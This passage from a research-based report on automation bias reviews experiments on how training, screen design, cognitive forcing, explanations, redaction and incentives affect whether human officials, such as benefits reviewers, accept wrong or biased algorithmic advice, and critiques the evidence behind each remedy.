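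Participants who had experienced failures checked the aid's advice significantly more. Those who followed false recommendations tended to be the ones who had checked least, but some people who checked too little still avoided the error. The researchers concluded that exposure to failures reduces the risk without necessarily removing it. The training directly affected checking, but with so few participants, the link between poor checking and wrong decisions is only suggestive evidence that the training would also prevent wrong decisions.

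The type of failure that people experience in training seems to matter a lot. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 participants with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group monitored the alarms more closely and overlooked fewer faults when the aid raised no alarm. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they accepted wrong diagnoses as often as the others.

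Experience therefore worked better than information, but only for the kind of failure people had experienced. In a benefits office, practising on claims where the model missed an error might teach officials to check unflagged claims more carefully, but leave them just as likely to accept a wrong flag. They would also need practice with wrong flags.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people had worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Failures affected people more than the aid's good performance did. This suggests that a few practice failures could affect even experienced staff, and that trainers could easily use too many. If the model is wrong on half of the practice claims but only a fifth of real ones, officials may develop the same general distrust as the Estonian pupils.

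### Do trained doctors still accept wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 experiment with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. That is far more training than a busy benefits office is likely to provide. The doctors diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

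These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received recommendations without errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

Doctors still lost 14 points when given wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but we can't tell from this trial whether the training helped. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, every doctor took the course beforehand, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same problem, because all 60 doctors in that trial had AI training.

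The 14-point difference may also overstate the harm that wrong advice does. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the difference could come from the other doctors not having correct advice on three cases. Only a third group without any advice could show how often doctors would have misdiagnosed those cases anyway.

### Are West Point cadets better because of their training?

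The military cadets in the target-identification experiment described earlier seem to do much better. Kahn and colleagues compared these West Point cadets, who learn about AI as part of their education, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Both groups decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

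These percentages are lower than the over-reliance rates because they include trials in which the advice was correct. For wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The difference is large on either measure. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain it but acknowledge they can't prove this.

The cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so they may differ from the public in ways other than their training. They were better at the task before they received any advice, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who is confident of the right answer has less reason to change it. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but each score is based on only five aircraft. The cadets also answered in 2025, while the public sample answered in 2022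 and came from nine countries.

One of the paper's own results counts against AI education as the explanation. The researchers measured each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. If learning about AI protected the cadets, people who scored higher on this measure should have accepted wrong advice less often. They did not, once the researchers controlled for group. The measure may be crude, but skill at the task, selection into the academy or military training in general could explain the difference just as well.

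Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). They infer that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice doesn't make them more open to correct advice. These figures probably can't support that conclusion. The researchers count people as following advice only if they change their answer to match it, so anyone whose first answer already matched the advice would count as not following it. They say they analysed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have included nearly all the trials with advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy trials, and about four-ninths of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The analysis includes 516.

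A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received correct advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice. This would also explain why the cadets appear to have rejected nearly 90% of correct advice, which is otherwise hard to believe. It remains unclear whether cadets are more or less willing than the public to accept correct advice when they disagree with it.

Cadets did pay more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to the description couldn't improve decisions in the experiment, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions. In an office,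 it would help only if the description of the aid's testing was accurate.

### Would general training against bias carry over?

The best evidence from people who work on public policy is for general training against biased judgement, but none of the experiments involved algorithmic advice. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A benefits official shows it if she assumes a flag is probably right and searches the file only for signs of undeclared earnings.

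The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through a business case about a racing team, modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before and after, they answered questions that tested whether they would look for evidence against a hypothesis or only for evidence in its favour. Full results came from 56 analysts and 116 master's students.

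Analysts and students both showed less confirmation bias after the training, and they improved by similar amounts. The improvement was also similar for questions about national risks and questions on other subjects. But a good deal of bias remained. On a scale from 0 (no confirmation bias) to 1 (bias on every question), even the analysts' lowest average was above 0.35.

All the participants received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with similar questions or from wanting to give the answers the trainers hoped for. The researchers switched the order of the two sets of questions for half of each group, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from one set being easier than the other. They tested people straight after the training and did not measure how long the improvement lasts. They cite a 2019 experiment by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge as evidence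 that debiasing training can improve decisions in the field.

Participants also tended to think they were less biased than the average person, and this belief was unrelated to how biased they were. An office that makes such training voluntary may therefore miss the officials who need it most.

The Inter-American Development Bank tested a course in behavioural economics for policymakers in a randomised experiment. *Debiasing Policymakers* (2024) reports that about 25,000 people had enrolled, and that the trained group scored 0.6 standard deviations higher than the control group on a survey test of problem-solving and decision-making. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained person did better than about 73% of untrained people. This is a large effect, but it was measured only on a test, so people may have learned what the course taught without using it in their jobs.

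A much cheaper method is to ask people to "consider the opposite", which means thinking of reasons why their first answer might be wrong. In a survey experiment on 1,221 public managers, this instruction reduced anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later judgements towards it. For example, an employee's rating from last year can influence this year's rating regardless of her performance.

An official who sees a flag before she opens the file could anchor on it, so the same instruction might help her. In a benefits office, the instruction could be a question: "If this flag is wrong, which document would show it?" That question directs her to evidence about the particular claim. But it could also lead her to find weak reasons to reject correct flags, so before she overrides a flag, she should also ask what would show that she is wrong.

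### What should a training module contain?

No experiment has tested a complete training module for benefits officials, but these results suggest how to design one. It would start with mistakes the office's own model has made. The trainer would explain which claims the model tends to get wrong and where in the file the contrary evidence usually is. An office that doesn't know when its model fails should find out before designing the course, because otherwise the trainer can offer little more than a general warning.

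Officials would spend most of the session deciding practice claims. These should include wrong flags, errors that the model failed to flag, and correct flags that look doubtful at first. After each decision, officials would learn the right answer and see the document that settled it. They need this feedback when they reject correct advice as well as when they accept wrong advice, since correcting only the second mistake would teach them to distrust the model.

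The first practice claims could include many wrong recommendations so that officials learn to recognise them. In later claims, the error rate should match the model's real one. If the model is right 80% of the time, a final set of 20 claims would have four wrong recommendations for officials to find among 16 correct ones. The trainer should also tell officials that the earlier set had more errors than usual.

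It is hard to say how often officials should repeat the course. Clerc and colleagues found effects after two days, while Puppart and Aru tested pupils in the same session as the lesson. The effects may well fade as officials return to everyday work, where most flags may be correct. The office could test officials on new practice claims after one month and again after six, and hold the next session when their error rates start to rise. Officials would also need a new session whenever the model changes, because they would otherwise look for the old version's mistakes.

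## Can the design of the screen make officials check the advice?

Officials may forget a training session, but they see the decision aid's screen every time they decide a claim, and its design can matter a lot. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, describes a 1992 study of pilots in a simulated engine fire. The engine that was not on fire was shut down by 75% of pilots whose automated checklist wrongly advised it, and by 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist.

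*Cognitive forcing* means designing a screen so that people have to think before they see or accept the advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

### The experiment that applied cognitive forcing to AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers in the US. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested both answers, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

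Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the system was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A comparison group had no AI system. The table shows the results for the first step, picking the ingredient.

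| | No AI system | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Screen designs that forced people to think about the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI system. For the full decision, which included the choice of substitute, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

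Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The published averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain on questions where the suggestion was wrong. If the system had been right only half the time, the same changes would have raised overall accuracy by about seven percentage points.

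These averages also imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which suggests that people became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad. The calculation is rough, partly because someone who never clicked to see a suggestion could count as having rejected it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so an office can't use this experiment to choose among them.

When the suggestion was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, but were only slightly less willing to use them on average (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and that difference was not significant. An office that chose the screen its staff preferred could therefore pick the one with which they accept the most wrong suggestions.

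To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. With forcing, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half with higher scores and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. But they analysed the two halves separately, and falls of 20 and 13 points could easily reflect the same underlying effect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites a second study with a similar result, in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more from seeing an explanation without a recommendation.

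### Should officials decide before they see the advice?

An official who records her own view before seeing the algorithm's flag can't use the flag as her starting point, and if it differs from her view, she has a reason to find out why. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the algorithm's advice after deciding for themselves.

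But people can still defer once the advice appears, as some participants did in the target-identification experiment described earlier. Deciding first might also make people keep their first answer when they should change it, a mistake that was common in the datasets Berger and colleagues combined.

The main drawback of having officials judge first is the time it takes, because they have to work through the file before they get any help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Rastogi et al., 2025) summarises two experiments on time pressure. Cao and colleagues found that people who had already decided were more likely to switch to the AI system's answer when they had more time. Swaroop and colleagues found that when time was short, showing the advice first seemed to give a better balance of accuracy and speed. An office that wants officials to judge first therefore has to allow time for it.

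Unlike the participants in these experiments, a reviewer in a benefits office may receive only claims that the model selected. She then knows the model's advice before she opens the file, so hiding the flag achieves nothing. If the office mixed in claims chosen at random, she could infer less from a claim's presence in her queue. This would also uncover some errors that the model misses, but reviewers would spend time on claims that nobody had a reason to suspect.

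### Do delays and advice on request help?

A delay gives people time to form their own view but doesn't make them do so. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested two ten-second pauses. When people's trust in the system was below 5 out of 10, they saw a message that the AI was thinking before they saw its advice. This did little to reduce inappropriate reliance and did not improve accuracy. When trust was above 8, people saw the advice at once but had to wait before making their final decision. Inappropriate reliance then fell and accuracy improved.

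The pause after the advice may have worked better than the pause before it because of people's trust rather than the timing, since people experienced the two pauses at different levels of trust. Ten seconds is too short to search a claimant's file, so in an office a pause would probably help only if the relevant document were already on the screen.

Showing advice only on request lets the official look at the file first and avoids the resentment that unsolicited advice can cause. However, an overconfident official may never ask for advice that would have corrected her, and a busy one may request it as soon as the claim opens, before thinking about the file.

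### Why researchers disagree about explanations

Several studies have found that explanations, which are meant to help people spot faulty advice, make them more willing to accept it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, instead of checking its content. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not consistently reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it. According to *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. In the police experiment, explanations made no significant difference to officers' trust.

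*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants in total and argues that explanations can help under the right conditions. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain from it. They skip the explanation if checking it is as hard as doing the task, but may use it and catch the error if checking is much easier. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises a Stanford analysis that reached much the same conclusion and also found that people need a reason to care about checking.

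The two sets of findings are compatible if the explanations differ in how easy they are to check. Suppose a full review of a claim takes 15 minutes. An explanation that lists "earnings, change of address, new employer" as the main factors saves an official almost no work, because she still has to review the claim to find out whether they matter. An explanation that puts the reported earnings next to the tax record, with a link to each, takes less than a minute to check.

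Even an explanation that is easy to check can mislead. The two earnings figures may both be accurate, but the flag will still be wrong if a payslip shows that the difference has an innocent cause. An official who checked only the explanation would find nothing wrong and trust the flag more. Such explanations can expose mistakes in the evidence the model used, but they rarely point to evidence it did not use.

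*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a similar objection to cognitive forcing. Forcing designs make people engage with an explanation of the machine's own recommendation, but don't help them judge the other options. An official deciding whether a claimant hid earnings also needs to see the evidence that she didn't.

### When should the screen show uncertainty?

A confidence figure is useful if it helps officials choose which recommendations to check. In the office from the earlier example, the aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Suppose it marks 400 as uncertain, including 170 of the wrong ones. Officials who checked only those 400 would look at 85% of the aid's mistakes. If the confidence figure were unrelated to accuracy, checking 400 would cover only about 80 mistakes, or 40%. The office should therefore find out how often recommendations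 at each confidence level are correct before it puts the figure on the screen.

The remaining 30 mistakes would carry a high confidence figure, and officials might accept them more readily than they would without one.

There is some evidence that showing the system's uncertainty helps. Citing a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, Jovchevski and colleagues report that automation bias tends to be stronger when people don't know how confident the system is in each case. But in the meal experiment, participants who saw a confidence figure did not differ significantly from those who saw only an explanation.

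A system can also give no advice when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this by having them make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI system that either advised on every decision or stayed silent on some. Silence made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did receive, and tended to make other people less likely to accept it. The researchers think this is mainly because confident people find it mentally tiring to keep comparing advice with their own opinion.

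The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. In an office where the advice is sometimes wrong, the same change could increase over-reliance. Showing no advice could also cause errors of omission if officials take its absence to mean that a claim is in order. The screen would have to distinguish clearly between "the model found no problem" and "the model did not assess this claim".

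### Can the system argue against its own advice?

The screen could show the payslip that an ordinary explanation leaves out, as a reason to doubt the flag. *Adjust for Trust* tested something similar by showing people arguments for the advice when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. Together, these reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. A benefits office can't ask officials to rate their trust on every claim, but it could show counterarguments to an official who has accepted her last 20 flags without opening a document.

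Jovchevski and colleagues recommend a related tool called a *defeater*, which they take from a 2025 framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind the advice, such as a warning that the tax record is three months old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence, such as the payslip, for a different conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias. Their proposal is philosophical, and they did not test it in an experiment.

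They acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload people or become a formality that everyone ignores. There are two further problems. If the software can find a payslip that fully explains a mismatch, the office would do better to stop the flag from appearing. Defeaters are therefore most useful when software can detect a possible conflict but a person has to resolve it. Officials might also assume that a flag without a defeater is reliable, and be misled when the system has missed one.

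The same article proposes *reflection machines*, which ask questions about the advice. One might ask an official why the model flagged the claim, what else could explain the difference, and what information the model may have overlooked. People might defer to the reflection machine as well, but the article argues that this risk is smaller because the machine asks questions instead of stating facts. That seems right, but a question also directs attention, so an official who has to answer one about the tax record may spend less time on the payslip.

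Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection takes time and that compulsory questions can lead to the rubber-stamping they are meant to prevent. They propose making the follow-up questions unpredictable and dependent on what the person has just written. This would make it harder to paste in a standard reply, but each exchange would take longer.

### Which questions should officials have to answer?

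*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question. The researchers gave 214 online participants in the UK and the US five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. They planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, and another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

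People who answered the questions about assumptions had the lowest over-reliance rate, and those who answered the "what if" questions had the highest. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. These comparisons show that one kind of question can work better than another, but they do not establish the paper's claim that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance. Answering both kinds brought no clear benefit.

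Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although those questions had the worst results. As in the meal experiment, participants' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

*Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can also make automation bias worse, but Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that have improved reliance on AI. Given these mixed results, an office shouldn't assume that a design will work just because it uses forcing.

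In a benefits office, a question about assumptions seems more suitable than a general request to reflect. An official who is asked "Does the tax record include anything that doesn't count as earnings?" knows what to look for in the payslip, whereas she could answer yes to "Have you considered all the evidence?" without looking at it.

### One claim on two screens

Suppose a claimant reports that she earned £900 in September, but the tax record shows £1,240. Her payslip, which is in the file, shows that the other £340 was repaid travel costs. Under this invented office's rules, travel costs don't count as earnings, so her payment should continue. The model doesn't read payslips, so it flags the claim.

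On the first screen, the official goes through these steps:

1. She sees a red banner that reads "High risk of undeclared earnings. Recommended action: stop payment. Confidence: 91%."
2. She reads the explanation, "Tax record exceeds reported earnings by £340", which is true.
3. She can open the payslip in another tab, but doesn't have to.
4. She clicks "Accept" to finish. If she clicks "Override" instead, she has to write a paragraph.

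The official can stop the payment in under a minute without knowing that the payslip exists. The explanation and the confidence figure make the wrong flag more convincing, and the buttons make accepting it easier than rejecting it.

The second screen uses the same model and the same file:

1. She sees the two earnings figures with the payslip beside them, but no recommendation.
2. She chooses what accounts for the difference: undeclared earnings, something that doesn't count as earnings, or "I can't tell from the file". She also selects the document that supports her answer.
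3. The model's flag appears: "Possible undeclared earnings. Reviewers confirmed 120 of the last 200 flags of this type. The model does not read payslips."
4. She keeps or changes her answer. Either choice takes one click and a short note of her reason.
5. If she can't tell, she asks the claimant for evidence instead of guessing.

The flag in step 3 describes a possible problem but doesn't tell her what to do about it. This wording may affect her decision. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and members of the public chose between medical and police help for people in a mental-health crisis. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. They did not show this bias when the system only displayed a flag. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* explains that the flag marked a predicted risk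 of violence and did not appear when the predicted risk was small. A weaker message could also lead officials to ignore correct warnings, so an office would have to measure that too.

The second screen makes it hard to decide without seeing the payslip, which addresses the weak form of automation bias. It can't prevent the strong form, because the official may correctly identify the travel costs in step 2 and still change her mind when she sees the flag. But the office would have a record of each such change and could count them. Her first judgement is also not fully independent, because the screen shows her the mismatch that the model detected. Without that hint, she would have to search the entire file.

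If the first screen takes two minutes per claim and the second takes six, an official who handles 40 claims would need another 160 minutes a day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. If the official used the longer screen for ten of the 40 claims, it would add 40 minutes. The office could use it for the types of flag that the model most often gets wrong. It should also use it for some other flags chosen at random, or officials may learn that a short screen means the flag is safe to accept.

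### Will officials learn to click through?

Most participants in these experiments used a forcing design for less than an hour. In the meal experiment, participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes. An official who handled 40 claims a day would see the same screen almost 9,000 times in a year of 220 working days, and by then she would know which answer lets her move on fastest.

If a screen demands effort on every claim, some officials may ignore the aid. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found it so demanding to weigh an AI system's advice that they stopped using the system. They also cite research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive many recommendations accept fewer of them. In their own experiment, participants who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the session went on, even though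 all of it was sound. A demanding screen could therefore reduce over-reliance at first and increase under-reliance later.

A screen that requires too little effort may have the opposite problem. In Spatola's research, people grew more reliant over time on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. If the same happens in a benefits office, a screen that gives direct answers could look like a success for months because officials work quickly and most flags are right. The damage would appear only when the model began to fail, for example after a change in the benefit rules. Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and describes the link between direct answers and reliance as an association, so the finding needs more support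 before an office bases a decision on it.

Officials also know the benefit rules, and their decisions affect real people, so they may check more carefully than online participants paid $2.50 to look at photographs of meals. But those participants had all the evidence in one photograph, and a design that makes an official stop and think will achieve little if finding the payslip still takes ten minutes. The percentages from the experiments are therefore unlikely to apply to officials, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain after the first few weeks.

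Some steps are harder to turn into a habit than others. An official can tick "I have reviewed the evidence" without reading anything, but she has to look at the file to select the document that explains a £340 difference. The office could also vary the questions and compare officials' answers with the documents they cite. If the typical time spent on a question falls from 40 seconds to three and nearly everyone gives the same answer, officials are probably answering without checking the file. The office should then replace or remove the question rather than add another, which would give officials one more thing to click through.

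## What reduces the unequal use of advice across groups?

Even if a screen makes an official open the payslip on every claim, she can judge the same evidence differently depending on who the claimant is. Suppose the aid flags two claimants whose payslips both show that the extra £340 was repaid travel costs. The official believes the first payslip and overrides the flag. She has heard that people from the second claimant's group forge documents, so she phones the employer, gets no answer and stops the payment. She looks diligent in the file because she checked the second claim more carefully than the first.

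The same thing can happen with favourable advice. If the aid recommends continuing both payments, she may agree at once for the first claimant but search the second claimant's file until she finds a reason to disagree. More time, a duty to give reasons and a better screen all encourage her to check, but they don't make her demand the same amount of proof from both claimants. They could therefore reduce automation bias without narrowing the adherence gap.

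### Does a fairer algorithm help?

One option is to stop the aid from using group membership. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back to the lender. In the main experiment, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. HR staff decided whom to hire for the adding task, and bank staff decided whom to lend to. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and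 their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 477 had advice from a "generic" AI system and 474 had advice from a "fair" one. Both systems were real models trained on the applicants' results. The generic system used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair system ignored gender and nationality. This made it less accurate, at about 85% compared with 91–92% for the generic system, although the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. They told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate and relying on the fair one would not.

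Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their reluctance to follow it as algorithm aversion.

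The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without an AI system, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. They showed no such preference with the fair system, and they favoured men with the generic one. An employer that only counted how many women its staff hired would have wrongly concluded that the fair system made hiring less fair, when it had removed a bias against men.

The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals who decided alone favoured Germans on average, and those who used the generic system also discriminated against Italians. This average combines opposing preferences, because German and Italian professionals each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. In an office with staff from both groups, such preferences could cancel out overall, even though each applicant's chances would depend on which professional handled the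 application.

Participants' preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one. This is partly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use unbiased advice as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. But the fair system did not reduce the influence of those preferences either.

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with them. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they could judge a person's particular situation better than an AI system could. They also wanted guidance on when to override it, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Thirteen people are too few to show how common these views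 are, but their responses suggest that staff are unlikely to correct a discriminatory system on their own initiative if their employer seems content with it.

These were mostly private-sector decisions about whom to hire or lend to. A benefits official doesn't choose between claimants or profit from choosing well, and the law sets out what each claimant is owed. She may therefore care more about equal treatment than the professionals did, or she may put her office's savings target first, as they put their employers' interests first.

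Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in a formal model that an algorithm designed to be fairer can even lead to less fair decisions when the person using it is biased. For example, an official who knows that a model ignores nationality might assume that its scores understate the risk of foreign claimants, and adjust for this herself. If the model had included nationality and shown no difference, she would have had less reason to do so.

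### What happened in courts and child protection?

Judges may depart from an algorithm's advice differently depending on the defendant's race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing. When judges departed from the advice, they tended to give some defendants shorter sentences because of characteristics such as age or employment, but being black was associated with a longer sentence. Making the advice fairer would not by itself change how judges depart from it.

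*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment in child protection. The experiment covered 4,681 cases in a US county and let teams of social workers consult a risk score for randomly selected families who had been reported. Without the score, the teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers took account of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no clear increase in harm. Among all children, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%.

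However, only about 4% of the sample were Black, so the trial could have missed a real increase in harm to those children. It also can't show whether a fairer score would work better than a less fair one, because it compared having a score with having none. The social workers decided in teams of about five, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams, so a benefits reviewer who works alone might gain less from it.

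### Can an office reward people for correcting bias?

In *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Li and Fan ran two experiments with real-world data to test an incentive for finding and correcting biased predictions. In the first, participants offered this incentive made less biased decisions than a control group, and their predictions were as accurate. The second compared the bias incentive with one for accuracy. Its advantage depended on participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking hard, and those with a greater need reduced bias more. Cognitive forcing also seemed to help such people most in the meal experiment, although the evidence there was weak.

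The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so an office can't tell from it whether the incentive would be worth the cost. The experiments also concern bias in the algorithm's predictions, which is a different problem from selective adherence. Rewarding people for noticing that a model is too harsh on one group gives them no particular reason to examine their own attitude to another group.

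A benefits office could make decisions worse by rewarding officials for the wrong thing. Suppose an official follows 60% of wrong adverse flags on group A and 40% of those on group B. If her bonus depends on closing the gap, she can earn it by following 60% of the wrong flags on group B as well, and more claimants will lose money they are owed. She could earn a bonus for overriding flags on group A by rejecting correct ones. It would be safer to reward her for the number of seeded cases she decides correctly, counted separately for each group, because she could then improve her results only by making better decisions.

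### What if officials can't see the group?

Officials will find it harder to treat groups differently if they don't know which group a claimant belongs to. *Redaction* hides this information by replacing identifying details with neutral labels. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that redacted police reports for prosecutors in a large US county. The software removed mentions of race, hair and eye colour, people's names and locations. It also removed police officers' names, because a prosecutor might remember where an officer works. It called a victim named Lucy Johnson "Victim 1" throughout, so a prosecutor could still follow who did what. It kept the word "black" where it described a jacket.

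A prosecutor first made a provisional decision from the redacted report. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photographs and video, made the final decision, and had to explain any change. The software gave no recommendation on whether to charge, so the pilot tested a remedy for unequal treatment in general, not for selective adherence.

A member of the research team tested the redaction by reading pairs of redacted reports, knowing that exactly one report in each pair involved a Black suspect, and trying to pick it out. The reader's score was equivalent to being right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer model scored about 63% when given only the alleged offence, 75% when given the redacted report and 92% when given the full report. Redaction therefore removed most, but not all, of the clues to the suspect's race.

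Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the roughly 400 cases they had first reviewed in redacted form, and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no significant effect of redacted review, but their estimate was compatible with anything from 40% lower odds of being charged to 40% higher. The comparison also wasn't fully randomized, because a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the redacted review.

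There may have been little bias for redaction to remove. The researchers had found no significant racial differences in the office's earlier charging decisions after accounting for the facts of each case. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, *Race and Class* (Robertson, Baughman and Wright, 2019) also found no evidence of racial bias among prosecutors in an experiment that randomly varied the race of suspects in invented cases. An office should therefore check its decisions for a gap between groups before it pays to hide information that might cause one.

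Redaction may not always favour minorities. In the pilot, prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects whose cases they had first reviewed in redacted form, compared with 51% of other Hispanic suspects. In the adjusted analysis, the effect of redaction did not differ significantly between Hispanic and white suspects, and the researchers had to infer who was Hispanic from surnames. But some officials may be more lenient towards a minority when they can see who belongs to it, as the Dutch civil servants were with the teacher who had a Moroccan surname, and hiding names would remove that leniency.

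After seeing the full file, prosecutors reversed about a third of their provisional decisions (144 of 416), usually from charging to dismissing the case. The full file contains evidence that the redacted report leaves out, so many of these reversals may have been justified. It also reveals the suspect's race, so bias can still affect the final decision. An office that uses this procedure should check whether officials reverse their decisions more often against one group, and read their explanations.

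### How much can redaction hide?

California has since required all its prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a redacted report. In 2025, prosecutors used one redaction program, bc2, to review at least 119,030 cases. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, which they developed, on police reports from across the United States. The program left a name, a mention of race or a banned physical description in 3.3% of the reports.

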